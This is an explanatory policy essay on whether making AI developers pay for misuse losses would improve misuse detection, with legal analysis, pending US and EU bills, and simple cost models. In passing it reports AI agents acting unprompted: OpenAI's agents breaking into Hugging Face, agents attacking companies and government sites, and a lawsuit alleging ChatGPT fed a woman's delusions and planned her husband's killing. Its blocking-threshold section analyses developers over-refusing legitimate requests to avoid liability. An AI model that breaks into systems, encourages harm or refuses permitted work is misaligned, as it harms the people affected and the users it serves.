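# Would making AI developers pay for misuse losses improve misuse detection?

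## Who pays when someone misuses an AI model

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to harm other people, for example by defrauding them, breaking into their computers or injuring them. The victim usually bears the loss. Lawmakers and legal scholars disagree about whether the companies that train AI models should pay instead, and whether having to pay would make those companies better at catching misuse.

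In a simple example of fraud, a man opens an account with a chatbot and asks for a series of messages written as if from a bank's security team. The messages are fluent and lack the spelling mistakes that used to give such scams away. He sends them to several thousand people, and one woman moves $5,000 to a bank account he controls.

The fraudster owes the money to the woman he defrauded, but the police may never find him, and if they do, he may have spent it. If nobody else has a duty to pay, she bears the loss. Her bank carried out the transfer, and a law could oblige it to refund her. Other possible payers are the chatbot's host, which runs the model for users, and its developer, which trained the model and decided how to release it. Often one company is both. An insurer might pay if the woman, the bank or the developer had bought a policy, though policyholders would then bear the cost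 through their premiums. A loss allocation is the rule, in law or in contract, that determines which of these parties pays.

### Misuse and unprompted model behaviour

Much of the 2026 debate about AI liability is about models that do harm nobody asked for, rather than about misuse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which distributes AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards.

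Misuse and unprompted actions by a model require different kinds of detection. When an agent escapes from a test, the developer is watching its own system, and no outside criminal is trying to fool the developer. A misuser hides his purpose and may make the same request as an honest customer. For example, a fraudster may ask for convincing fake bank messages, and so may a company that trains office staff to recognise scams. Better containment of agents would do little to help a developer tell them apart. The legal position also differs, because a developer can blame the user for misuse but has no user to blame when a model acts unprompted.

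Politicians often conflate the two. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a group of US senators proposed liability for the misuse of advanced models, arguing in part that it would push companies to combat rogue agents. Some cases do involve both. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan for killing him. If the allegations are true, the woman misused the model, but the model also helped create her wish to do so.

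### Ways to allocate a loss

Strict liability is a duty to pay for a loss regardless of how careful one was. Under this rule, a developer would owe the $5,000 even if it ran the best detection system in the world. It could avoid paying only by preventing the loss or by turning away the customers who might cause one. Liability for defective products is less strict: the manufacturer pays without proof of carelessness, but only if the product had a defect. US law is less strict still. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that since 1998 the leading legal guide has advised judges to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the designer was careful.

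Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for losses only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it can avoid paying by taking that care and keeping records that show it. The American judge Learned Hand considered a party careless if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. According to Hyperdimensional, few people have sued software companies successfully, partly because lawyers have struggled to establish what counts as reasonable care by a software developer.

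A legislature can also require a particular kind of business to refund a particular kind of loss, regardless of fault. Britain has done this since October 2024 for many bank-transfer scams. The business that pays under such a rule is an intermediary, a party whose service the wrongdoer used to reach the victim. A British bank must refund the customer unless it stops the payment before it leaves or shows that an exception applies, such as gross negligence by the customer.

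Private contracts also assign losses within payment card networks. Banks and merchants that join a network accept its rules on who absorbs a fraudulent payment. Those rules often place the loss on whichever side failed to adopt a required security measure, so a member can avoid the loss by adopting it. The software industry now allocates losses by contract too, mostly by having customers agree that the developer owes nothing. Hyperdimensional proposes a more generous version for AI, in which AI systems negotiate risk-sharing terms between a developer and each business customer, and the developer gets a shield against lawsuits in return. This approach is weaker for misuse because the woman who lost $5,000 never signed anything with the developer. She would depend on whatever terms lawmakers required the contracts to include for outsiders.

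A safe harbour protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Hyperdimensional discusses one form in which an industry or standards body would write down best practices, and a company that followed them would be safe from lawsuits. A company with a better idea could ignore the list and rely on its insurance. The safe harbour gives developers certainty, but a developer that follows the listed practices has no financial reason to catch misuse that those practices miss, however large the loss.

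### The least-cost avoider

The most influential answer to the question of who should pay comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents*, he argued that a loss should often fall on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, known as the "cheapest cost avoider" or least-cost avoider. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, called it the most important book on the theory of tort (the law of civil wrongs) in fifty years. *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, describes Calabresi's idea as a proposal to replace fault with simpler rules of strict liability. The aim was to minimise the sum of three costs: accidents and efforts to avoid them, spreading losses among people, and running the legal system.

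*A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* describes an accident that happens with a given probability unless at least one party pays a fixed cost to prevent it. The same model can be applied to the fraud, with invented numbers and three parties instead of two. Suppose a bank customer has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $5,000 to a scam of this kind, an expected loss of $50. The customer could prevent it by checking every message and phone call, at a cost of $80 in time and worry. The developer could prevent it for $20 per customer, and the bank for $10.

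If the customer bears the $50 loss, she does nothing, because preventing it would cost her $80, and the scams continue. If the developer bears it, the developer spends $20 to prevent it. If the bank bears it, the bank prevents it for $10, which makes the bank the least-cost avoider. This doesn't mean that the bank or the developer did anything wrong, because Calabresi's test compares what prevention would have cost each party and doesn't judge their past conduct.

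The same arithmetic shows what happens when a party pays only part of the loss. Call the fraction of misuse losses that an intermediary expects to pay itself its borne share, *s*. With probability *p* and loss *L*, an intermediary that looks only at its own costs will buy a precaution of cost *c* only if

*c* < *s* × *p* × *L*

For the developer in the example, spending $20 is worthwhile only if *s* is above 40 percent. If it bears 10 percent of the losses, it expects to pay $5 a year per customer, so it would rather pay that than spend the $20. The cost *c* includes engineers, computers and the business lost to false positives, since users may go elsewhere if the system wrongly flags or blocks their legitimate uses.

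Real precautions lower the chance of a loss without removing it, and nobody knows the true costs. The uncertainty about costs is a serious problem. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa studied accidents that either of two parties could prevent, and showed that putting the loss on the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost does not always lead to the cheapest prevention. When the parties cannot observe each other's costs and cannot work out which of them could prevent the accident more cheaply, they cannot predict whom a court will hold responsible. A bank and an AI developer are in roughly that position. Each knows little about the other's detection systems, and each could assume that the other will have to pay.

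Calabresi's second kind of cost is a separate reason to shift losses from victims to companies. A company with millions of customers can spread a $5,000 loss across its prices without customers noticing, while the same loss may take most of one person's savings. This is a reason to compensate victims even if the company catches no more fraudsters, so it doesn't show whether detection would improve.

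### What developers do now

Developers already try to detect misuse, although they seldom pay for the losses it causes. The large ones forbid fraud, hacking and violence in their terms of use and train their models to refuse plainly harmful requests. Many also run misuse classifiers, which are models that score requests, answers or accounts for signs of misuse. Developers also use staff and software to monitor use over time, across conversations and accounts, and close accounts that look criminal. OpenAI and Anthropic publish occasional reports on operations they have shut down.

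How much a company can see of a fraud depends on its role. A developer that hosts its own model can read the fraudster's requests, but it does not normally learn that a victim lost $5,000. The victim's bank has a record of the transfer but doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. If another company hosts the model, that company has the conversations, and the developer may see nothing.

### Unsettled law in the United States and the European Union

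It is unclear under American law whether a developer owes anything for a user's crime. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who owes damages when AI agents cause harm or on how careful developers have to be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told her it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do. Courts are now hearing cases that may settle part of the question. In one, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A House bill would make it easier for third parties to sue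 developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, while a White House framework advised that states should not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*.

New European Union legislation does not help the woman in the example. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, liable for defects without proof of fault. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. As of late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A victim can claim for death, injury,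 damage to property and the loss of private data. Pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from those kinds of damage, does not by itself trigger liability, and money sent to a fraudster almost certainly counts as this kind of loss. Only individuals can claim for their own damage, so a business that hackers have shut down cannot use the directive either.

If a misuser physically injures someone, the victim has a better chance of compensation. Once the victim proves that a defect helped to cause the damage, the European Parliament and Council do not let the manufacturer pay less because a third party also contributed, and no contract can exclude the liability. Whether a misused model is defective depends on the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble to their law extends foreseeable use to some misuse, but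 its examples are misuse by children and by a machine operator who loses concentration. Elsewhere it refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Fraud and assault are predictable but not lawful, so courts will have to decide whether foreseeable use includes them.

The Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over harm from AI under other rules. It proposed the text in September 2022, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's history of the file. Under the draft's two main provisions, courts would have presumed a causal link between an AI system and the damage unless the defendant disproved it, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. These provisions would have eased the burden of proof but would not have obliged a developer to pay for every misuse. In 2025 Parliament's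 internal market committee judged the law premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it that October. Two months later Parliament's legal affairs committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

The incidents with AI agents reopened the argument. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist members called for the directive's return, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm, as the maker of an exploding phone charger would be. Stanciuc reported that Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already gives Europe a full set of rules. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the Commission's decision, telling members that national governments had been reluctant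 and that no agreement was in sight, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, as Soares also reported. That is a serious gap for victims, but it matters less for detection. A developer that expects to lose $5,000 whenever it misses a fraud has the same reason to look for fraud whether the money goes to the victim or the state. However, fines under the AI Act depend on whether a company broke the Act's rules, rather than on each fraud it misses, and a developer can follow all of those rules and still have customers who commit fraud.

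## The case for making developers pay

Supporters of liability argue that AI developers can do the most to stop misuse, while other people bear the losses when developers fail. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, writes that "those best positioned to prevent harm face the least accountability." It argues that the leading developers have exclusive control over the design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms that determine, for example, whether a model helps a terrorist build a bioweapon.

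In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Mackenzie Arnold (2023) of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, applied the argument to misuse. Criminal and civil law already penalise attackers, but Arnold points out that liability does little to deter people who know they are breaking the law. Such people often have too little money to compensate their victims. Developers have both money and control over who uses their models, yet a court may treat the user's crime as an intervening cause, which breaks the legal link between the developer's conduct and the harm. Arnold adds that developers may act as if they will escape liability even where they would not. This matters because developers decide how much to spend on detection based on the liability they expect.

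In the bank scam, the developer has more control over the loss than the targets do. A developer that hosts its own model can see one account asking for security warnings in the name of six different banks, and can compare that account with millions of others. Improving its misuse classifier protects the targets of every fraudster who uses the model, whereas the targets can only protect themselves one at a time. But if the fraudster pays $20 a month and the developer bears none of the $5,000 loss, the developer makes money from his account until somebody complains.

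Competition makes this worse, because a developer that turns away suspicious customers may lose them, along with some honest ones, to a less careful rival. Arnold says that legal uncertainty about duties to monitor and report harm puts safe companies at a competitive disadvantage, which a rule for all developers would remove. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers also use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses, which can do little to test or fix the model.

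Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, compares AI to ordinary products. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), he said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures a child, and that he sees no reason to treat AI differently. The analogy is weaker for misuse because a model that writes a convincing scam message has done what its user wanted, unlike a toy car that breaks. Supporters also often cite payment cards, which are a closer precedent. Banks have to refund most card fraud, and they built elaborate systems to detect it.

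### A model of detection spending

A simple model from the economics of accidents puts numbers on the argument. The developer spends *x* a year on detection, and misuse then causes losses of *L*(*x*), which fall as *x* rises. A developer with borne share *s* chooses the *x* that minimises its own costs:

*x* + *s* × *L*(*x*)

Society bears *x* + *L*(*x*), which equals the developer's sum only if the developer bears every loss (*s* = 1).

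Suppose, with invented figures in millions of dollars, that

*L*(*x*) = 100 × exp(−*x*/20)

With no detection, misuse costs $100 million a year. Every $14 million spent on detection halves the remaining losses. The first million prevents almost $5 million in losses, and each later million prevents less than the one before.

The developer will keep spending until another million would save it less than a million. At any point, another million prevents about one-twentieth of the remaining losses, and the developer gains only the fraction *s* of that. It therefore stops once the remaining losses have fallen to 20/*s*. Solving for *x* gives

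*x* = 20 × ln(5*s*)

for any *s* above 0.2. At 0.2 or below, even the first million costs the developer more than it saves, so it spends nothing.

| Borne share | Detection spending ($m) | Remaining losses ($m) | Total cost to society ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 67 | 75 |
| 0.2 or less | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Making the developer pay for half of misuse losses achieves most of the benefit of making it pay for all of them. Raising its share from 20 to 50 percent saves society $42 million a year, while raising it from 50 to 100 percent saves only another $6 million. A small share, such as 10 percent, costs the developer $10 million a year but doesn't improve its detection.

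AI developers already spend money on detecting misuse, perhaps because scandals drive away customers and attract regulators. Those consequences are something like bearing a share of the losses, and liability would add to that share. How much liability would improve detection depends on how large the share already is, which nobody has measured.

The model makes strong assumptions, including that the developer knows the losses and that victims can claim for them. If only one victim in ten can show that a fraudster used a particular model, the developer bears about 0.1 of the losses, even if the law requires it to pay for all of them. Courts could in principle correct for this by awarding ten times the loss in each case they hear, but they would need to know how many cases never reach them, and companies can currently withhold much of that information. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told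 senators that no law obliges AI companies to report when hostile actors exploit their most advanced models, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

The second assumption is that detection works. If detection were less effective and the 20 in the formula became 50, a developer that bore every loss would spend $35 million and still leave $50 million of losses, and one that bore half would spend nothing. If the 20 became 100, no developer would spend anything, whatever its share, and liability would move money from developers to victims without stopping any misuse.

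The model also assumes that the developer can pay. A company worth $10 billion cannot bear more than a tenth of a $100 billion loss, whatever the law requires. The Future of Life Institute argues for liability partly because a single failure of a powerful model could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb, but that damage may also be more than the developer could absorb. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If an AI system did limited damage but could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay for the risk while it still could. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, and strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

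### Strict liability and negligence

The model assumes strict liability, so the developer pays for losses however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it had spent too little. Suppose a court knew all the figures and considered $32 million a year to be reasonable care. A developer that spent $32 million would owe victims nothing, while for one that spent less, spending and compensation would total at least $52 million. The developer would therefore spend $32 million, as it would under strict liability, but victims would bear the remaining $20 million of losses.

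Courts don't know all the figures, so they could require too little spending or too much. If a court considered $10 million enough, the developer would spend $10 million and losses would be $61 million. If the court required $45 million, the developer would spend that too, because ignoring the standard would cost it $52 million. Under strict liability, the developer works out the right amount instead of a judge, and it knows far more about its own systems.

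Negligence is hard for victims to prove, as well as for judges to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill, calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when the evidence about safety choices is inside the developers' laboratories. Strict liability removes that burden, though victims would still have to prove that the model contributed to the harm.

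The two rules also encourage different kinds of detection. Negligence rewards precautions that a court can recognise, such as a written policy, a standard classifier or a team of reviewers, while strict liability rewards anything that reduces losses. Under strict liability, a developer would have reason to try a method that no competitor uses, to keep improving after it had matched the rest of the industry, and to turn away a group of customers whose misuse cost more than their fees. Arnold reports a similar argument for product liability, that companies are less tempted to follow safety procedures just for show because courts look at how much safety is technically feasible.

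Critics of negligence tend to overlook that it can keep a developer's spending up even when many victims never sue. Suppose the developer therefore expects to pay only 40 percent of the losses for which it is liable. Under strict liability, it would cut its spending to $14 million, and losses would rise to $50 million. Under negligence with a $32 million standard, spending any less than the standard would leave it expecting to pay 40 percent of all the losses. Its total cost would then be at least $34 million, so it would meet the standard.

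This advantage disappears if courts make a careless developer pay only for the misuse that proper care would have stopped, as tort law normally requires. Taking too little care would then cost about $26 million, and the developer would go back to spending $14 million. The developer's spending would therefore depend largely on whether judges could tell which frauds a better classifier would have caught.

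### The September 2026 hearing

Most American proposals for liability address hacking or very large disasters. Senator Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 after a series of attacks by AI agents on companies and government websites. He complained that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then immediately say "we're not responsible for it" (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). He said that if a recklessly made agent crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, its makers should be responsible.

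Most of the hearing dealt with agents that act unprompted, but it also covered misuse. According to 葉, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described a model that had guided attackers into the control network of a water facility and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on login credentials. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, raised the risk of AI-powered fraud.

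Ohm proposed amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that victims could sue developers and deployers (businesses that put a model to use) when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. Ohm also proposed holding both strictly liable for serious physical injury or death tied to an AI-related cyber incident. LaCasse's account of the second proposal refers to cyber incidents in general, so the proposal would seem to include attacks that a person ordered. If criminals used an agent to disable a hospital, an injured patient would have a claim without proving carelessness, but a customer who lost money in the same attack would not have a strict liability claim.

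Ohm thought existing law might be enough in some cases. Roll Call reported that he considered state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices possible bases for holding AI companies accountable, and he called the common law "flexible and adaptable". Criminal law is more difficult, he said, because hacking offences can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. That is a problem when an agent acts unprompted. In a misuse case, the user has the intent, but it is difficult to connect the developer to it.

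### Which bills cover misuse

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the day after the hearing, would amend the same hacking law and appears to cover misuse, but only for hacking. According to 葉, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it had failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators would be liable for recklessly causing damage with an agent. 葉 mentions no exception for developers when a user ordered the attack.

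This is a form of negligence. The words "should have known" matter for detection because they prevent a developer from escaping liability by declining to test its model. Since leading developers already test their models for hacking ability, most cases would probably depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Roll Call had described Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless design", which would be harder for victims to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards.

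Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences. That threat could deter them even where damages would exceed everything the company owned, though prison would presumably apply only to the worst failures. The bill would not help the woman who lost $5,000, because the man who deceived her did not need to hack anything.

A week later, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). This rule is stronger than Hawley and Murphy's, but it may not cover much misuse. The press release, which Targeted News Service carried, describes the draft as a way to hold developers accountable for harm that their agents cause. That might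 include an agent that breaks into a computer on a criminal's orders, but it is a poor description of a chatbot that only writes messages for a fraudster to send, since the fraudster carries out the harmful act himself.

The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, leaves out misuse more clearly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. This would give developers a reason to contain their agents better but no new reason to look for fraudsters among their customers.

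Two broader proposals treat AI systems as products. Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds on which a victim could sue under the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous. The bill does not require specific safety steps. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *AI LEAD Act*, says that liability itself would give developers the incentive to design and deploy their products safely.

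The AI LEAD Act deals with misuse mainly by making deployers liable if they intentionally use a system contrary to its intended use, which puts the loss back on the wrongdoer. To hold the developer liable, the victim would probably have to argue that a model without adequate misuse safeguards has a negligent or defective design. Courts might accept this argument if the model gave step-by-step help with an attack, but they would have more trouble accepting it if the model wrote a polite message about a bank account.

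Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill with a similar structure in March 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's analysis, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, explains that developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. The draft also treats deployers who intentionally misuse a system as its developers. Unlike the EU directive, it covers financial harm, so the bank customer's $5,000 would be a type of loss it covers, but she would still have to connect that loss to a fault or defect in the developer's model.

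The Future of Life Institute's model bill has the clearest strict liability rule for misuse and the highest threshold. The rule applies only if a model causes more than 100 deaths, more than 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over 12 months. It covers general-purpose models that are powerful enough to cause such harm and were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The institute gives the example of a model helping with a bioweapon, which would normally be misuse. Victims could recover the full amount from any responsible developer, and contracts requiring other companies to reimburse the developer would be void.

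Arnold's 2023 recommendations are similar in scope and include strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The case for strict liability is strong because the potential losses are so large. But developers are least able to pay losses of that size, so the share they bear could be small even under the strictest rule. Individual fraud losses are small enough for a developer to pay, but none of these proposals would make it refund scam victims automatically, as Britain requires banks to do.

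### The White House position

The Trump administration opposes most new regulation but says it supports liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reported that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, believe existing liability laws work better than new rules. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

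Relying on existing law lets courts adapt general principles to new facts, and it lets a developer that faces damages choose the cheapest way to prevent harm instead of following a list of official precautions. But the approach works only if existing law actually makes developers pay. Stanciuc also reported a warning from Weil, who teaches at the University of Houston, that an AI agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted and that current law might hold nobody liable. In misuse cases a human is liable, but the developer can argue that the misuser alone caused the loss.

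The administration's proposals would strengthen that defence. Its March 2026 policy framework says states should not be allowed to penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. That describes misuse almost exactly. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* calls the proposal "something like a liability shield" and compares it with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts.

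The shield's effect would depend on what "penalise" means. States would keep their general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers, and a narrow reading might block only fines and similar penalties, while a broader one would also block ordinary lawsuits for damages. Since most American tort law is state law, developers would then bear almost none of the losses from misuse unless Congress created a federal claim. Bessent's principle would still apply to a model that acted unprompted, but a developer would have little financial reason to look for people using its model for fraud.

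## The case against relying on liability

The simple model of detection spending assumes that a developer can reduce misuse losses only by paying for better detection. In practice, a developer can also cut its legal bill cheaply by refusing more requests, turning away whole groups of customers, or keeping fewer records that a victim could use in court. None of these makes detection more accurate. Some critics therefore expect liability mostly to make developers refuse more and disclose less. Others want governments to specify required safeguards in advance, with liability as a supplement.

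### The blocking decision

A developer can convert a misuse classifier's score into a probability of misuse, but must then decide how high that probability has to be before it blocks a request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each misuse it fails to block costs victims $10,000, while each legitimate request is worth $50 more to the user than its price and earns the developer a margin of $1.

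If the probability of misuse is *q*, society does better to block the request when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit:

10,000 × *q* > 51 × (1 − *q*)

This holds when *q* is above about 0.5 percent, or one request in 200. A developer with borne share *s* compares the damages it expects to pay with the margin it expects to earn, so it blocks when

*s* × 10,000 × *q* > 1 × (1 − *q*)

A developer that pays for every loss (*s* = 1) blocks any request with more than about a 0.01 percent chance of misuse. It would refuse a request that was 99.9 percent likely to be honest, such as one from a company that trains office staff and wants sample scam messages. It does so because it bears the whole loss if it wrongly answers, while the user bears nearly all of the loss from a wrongful refusal.

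If the developer bore a much smaller share of the losses, its blocking threshold would be correct. With a share of about 2 percent, which is the developer's $1 as a fraction of the full $51, it would block above 0.5 percent, as society would want. But a 2 percent share is far too small to make it invest in accuracy.

Suppose each request in a batch of 100,000 has a 0.1 percent probability of misuse. About 100 of them are harmful and would cost victims $1 million in total, while the rest are worth about $5.1 million to the users and the developer combined. Society is better off letting the batch through than blocking it. A better classifier that could pick out exactly the 100 harmful requests would prevent $1 million of losses without blocking any others, so it would be worth building at any cost below $1 million.

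| Borne share | Developer blocks above | What happens to the batch | Most the developer would pay for the better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | answered | $0 |
| 2% | 0.5% | answered | $20,000 |
| 10% | 0.1% | borderline | $100,000 |
| 50% | 0.02% | blocked | $100,000 |
| 100% | 0.01% | blocked | $100,000 |

Whatever share of the misuse losses the developer bears, it will pay at most $100,000 for a classifier worth $1 million. If its share is 10 percent or less, it answers the batch and pays that share of the losses, so the classifier becomes more valuable to it as the share rises. If its share is above 10 percent, it blocks the whole batch and owes nothing, so the classifier would only recover $100,000 of lost margin.

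The developer chooses both how much to spend on accuracy and how readily to block, and adjusting the share of misuse losses it bears generally cannot correct both choices. With a share of 2 percent, it weighs missed misuse against false positives as society would, but it spends too little on accuracy because it bears only about a fiftieth of either cost and still pays its engineers in full. To get both choices right, it would have to pay for all the misuse it missed and also compensate honest users for the $50 they lose when it wrongly refuses them. Liability to victims covers only the missed misuse, so it would be enough only for a developer whose prices capture nearly all the value of honest use, which would lose almost as much as society does from a false positive.

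Competition brings real developers somewhat closer to that position. If each wrongful refusal had a 10 percent chance of driving away a customer worth $200 in future profit, it would cost the developer $21 instead of $1, and a fully liable developer would block requests with more than a 0.2 percent chance of misuse. Critics accuse websites of removing lawful posts to avoid liability, but an AI developer may have more to lose from annoying a user, since many of its users pay. But if every developer faced the same liability, an annoyed user would have fewer alternatives.

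### Strict liability, negligence and useful answers

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School makes the legal version of this argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that helps a criminal email malware more efficiently. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay merely for releasing such a useful model. If courts did, developers would have reason to make their models "clam up" about subjects like safe doses of a common medicine, because a few users might use the answer to harm themselves.

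One reply is that a business that cannot pay for the harm it causes should shrink, as an English judge argued about dangerous machines in 1880. This reasoning depends on the business collecting most of the benefit it creates. Ramakrishnan's counterexample is vaccines, which benefit many people who never buy them, and some of which liability has probably driven from the market.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, and Gabriel Weil would instead keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy doesn't change what a developer does with a particular request. In the blocking example, a grant of $50 million would leave the threshold at 0.01 percent. A payment of $50 for each legitimate request answered would raise it to 0.5 percent, but the government would have to know which requests were legitimate, which the classifier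 cannot reliably determine.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a court can consider the benefit to honest users. A developer that blocked at 0.5 percent would owe nothing for the misuse it let through, so it would have no reason to block at 0.01 percent. This depends on judges and juries finding roughly the right threshold after hearing from a victim who lost $10,000 and from none of the users who got a useful answer. Ramakrishnan accepts that legal costs and mistaken verdicts would still cause some excessive caution, and suggests that judges dismiss many weak claims early. He still thinks developers should bear some liability for misuse.

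### Rules that depend on knowledge

Some liability rules apply only if a company knew about the wrongdoing. These rules spare companies that had no way of stopping a crime, but they can also make it cheaper for companies not to look for crimes.

If a developer is liable only for losses from accounts it knew about, monitoring can leave it worse off. Suppose 100 fraudsters hold accounts with a developer and each will cause a loss of $10,000. If the developer does no monitoring, it owes nothing and the victims lose $1 million. If its reviewers examine all 100 accounts, close 80 and mistakenly clear 20, the victims lose $200,000. But the developer knew about the 20 accounts it cleared, so it owes that $200,000 on top of the reviewers' salaries, even though it prevented $800,000 of losses. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada raise a similar difficulty, because they rely partly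 on what OpenAI had noticed about the attacker's account.

A rule that also covers what the company should have known, like the one in Hawley and Murphy's bill, narrows this gap. But a court must then decide how much monitoring a reasonable developer would do, which is a negligence question with the usual problems of proof. Under strict liability, what the company knew or should have known doesn't matter. The developer in the example would owe $1 million without monitoring and $200,000 with it, so it would monitor as long as the reviewers cost less than $800,000.

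That calculation assumes victims can prove that the developer's model contributed to their losses. If the proof comes from the developer's own monitoring, monitoring may still increase what the developer pays.

### Investigation and disclosure

Ramakrishnan considers liability's most disturbing weakness to be that testing can create evidence against the company that does it. When a company tests a product and finds a danger, victims' lawyers can use the record to show that the product causes harm and that the company knew. A company that knew may owe punitive damages as well as compensation. Continued testing helps a company show that it was diligent, but it also produces more evidence that its opponents can use.

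Makers of chemicals, cars and household goods face the same temptation, but American regulators can require them to test their products or report dangers. AI developers face much weaker requirements and have most of the expertise on their own models, so society depends on them to discover the risks.

Switching to strict liability would not fix this. Evidence of bad conduct would still raise punitive damages and jury awards, and evidence that a model contributed to a harm would become more costly to the company, since it could no longer defend itself by showing reasonable care. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing whether to let anyone download a model. Victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove that the attacker used a downloaded model than one run on the developer's own service, where use is logged, so the developer could face less legal risk from the more dangerous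 form of release. Under negligence, a court might at least find the release itself careless.

The same reasoning applies to routine misuse monitoring. A developer that keeps conversation logs for a year can link more accounts, but it also holds more evidence that a victim could demand. A developer worried mainly about lawsuits might delete the logs after a week, which would make its detection worse.

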